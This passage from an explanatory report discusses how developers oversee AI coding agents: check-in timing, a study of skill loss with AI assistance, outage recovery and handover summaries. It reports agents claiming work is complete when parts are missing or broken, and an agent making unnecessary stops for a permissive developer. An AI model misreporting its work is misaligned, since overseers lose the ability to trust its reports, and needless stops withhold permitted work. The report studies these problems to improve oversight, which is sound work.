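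Some experimental evidence supports checkpoints. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared a single check at the end with checks at intermediate points chosen by a model that minimises total time. Participants oversaw a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game, making mistakes copied from real agents. Shukla and colleagues cite what appears to be the same experiment, in which 81% of 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks. This preference is weaker evidence than a count of errors caught would be, and errors in a shopping cart are easier to see than errors in 60 files of code.

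Developers' stated preferences support the same conclusion. Eleven of the 21 engineers in Shukla's survey wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two more wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up. In the larger survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to stop before it changed critical, live or security-related code, and 57% wanted it to ask if their instructions were unclear.

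Shukla and colleagues built an agent that learns when to check in with a developer from that developer's past approvals and refusals. In a test with a simulated cautious developer, an AI judge rated four of 11 changes as needing review. The agent stopped at all four and at two others, while Claude Code with written rules stopped at two of the four. With a simulated permissive developer, the new agent made four unnecessary stops and Claude Code made none. No real developer took part, so the test shows that a learned rule for when to check in can work as designed, but not that it improves anyone's decisions.

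### Working alongside the AI

The remaining arrangement is to share the work throughout. The best evidence on how that affects a person's knowledge comes from a learning experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

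| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People | 26 | 26 |
| Average time on the tasks | About 23 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |

The difference in time was not statistically significant, but the difference in scores was (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). These averages come from Anthropic's summary of the study, which was part of the company's fellowship programme. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill a person needs when an agent stops with something broken. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI did better because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

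Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Seven people asked it only conceptual questions, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65%. The four who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result scored 86%. The groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious or capable may have asked the better questions.

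The experiment measured how well people had learned something new, minutes after they first encountered it. It did not test whether an experienced developer loses an old skill over a year, and it did not involve an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, because people would spend less time thinking about what to ask, but they did not test that.

Results from other trials differ in size and even direction. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. It also cites a set of trials, with 1,222 participants in all, in which assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42. In both, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished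 text or solutions. Participants again chose how to use the assistant rather than being randomly assigned, but the same difference has now appeared several times. A developer can act on it with little effort by questioning the agent about a change before accepting it.

### When the service is down

Time pressure returns once the software is in use. Suppose the new payments code goes live and, at two in the morning, customers can no longer pay. The engineer on call did not write the code, and if an agent did, perhaps nobody on the team can explain it. If the shop loses £200 a minute and the engineer takes a minute to read each of the 60 changed files, the shop will have lost £12,000 by the time the engineer has read them all.

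The equivalent of a minimal risk manoeuvre is to restore the previous version, which might take three minutes and cost £600. The engineer can do this without understanding the fault, but only if the change is reversible. If the new code has already rewritten the customer records in a form that the old code cannot read, the engineer has to diagnose the problem while the service is down. A team can prepare for this by testing before each release that the previous version can be restored, and by keeping changes to stored data separate from changes to the program.

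The claim that engineers cope worse with an outage in code an agent wrote than in their own is based here on analogy with plants and aircraft, and on the debugging gap in the Trio experiment. The situation is probably becoming more common, since operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, grew from 14% to 21% of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The survey by Wu and colleagues included 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, they gave approval without close review more often than other developers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

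### What a handover summary should contain

An agent that stops after two hours has time to produce a summary, unlike a car that has ten seconds to hand over control. The summary contents below are mostly inferred from handovers in other fields.

| Content | In the payments example | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| The decision and its consequence | Old or new rounding; the new one changes some refunds by a penny | The remote worker in the school bus case could answer without knowing what the car would do next |
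| Why the agent stopped | Two refund tests fail | Drivers in a simulator did worst when a car announced only what it was doing |
| The present state | 60 files changed, nothing live | A person who takes over needs to know what is already in effect |
| Workarounds in force | One slow test switched off | Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it |
| Evidence | The test results themselves | Agents sometimes report work as finished when it is not |

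The survey by Wu and colleagues directly supports the last row. In it, 41% of developers said they often saw an agent report work as complete when parts were missing or broken. A summary written by the same agent can repeat the mistake, so the test results should come directly from the testing software. One respondent also wanted the agent to test its work and explain its changes before requesting approval.

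Shukla and colleagues' agent gives a brief reason for each check-in, and its closing summary separates the stops triggered by a fixed or learned rule from those the language model initiated. This could help a developer decide which rules to loosen, but in their evaluation they counted check-ins and did not test whether the summary helped anyone. A company could test this by planting a fault in an interrupted task, giving that task to several developers with different summaries, and recording who finds the fault and how long it takes. Some developers should get only the list of changes, because a fluent summary may lead people to skip reading the code.
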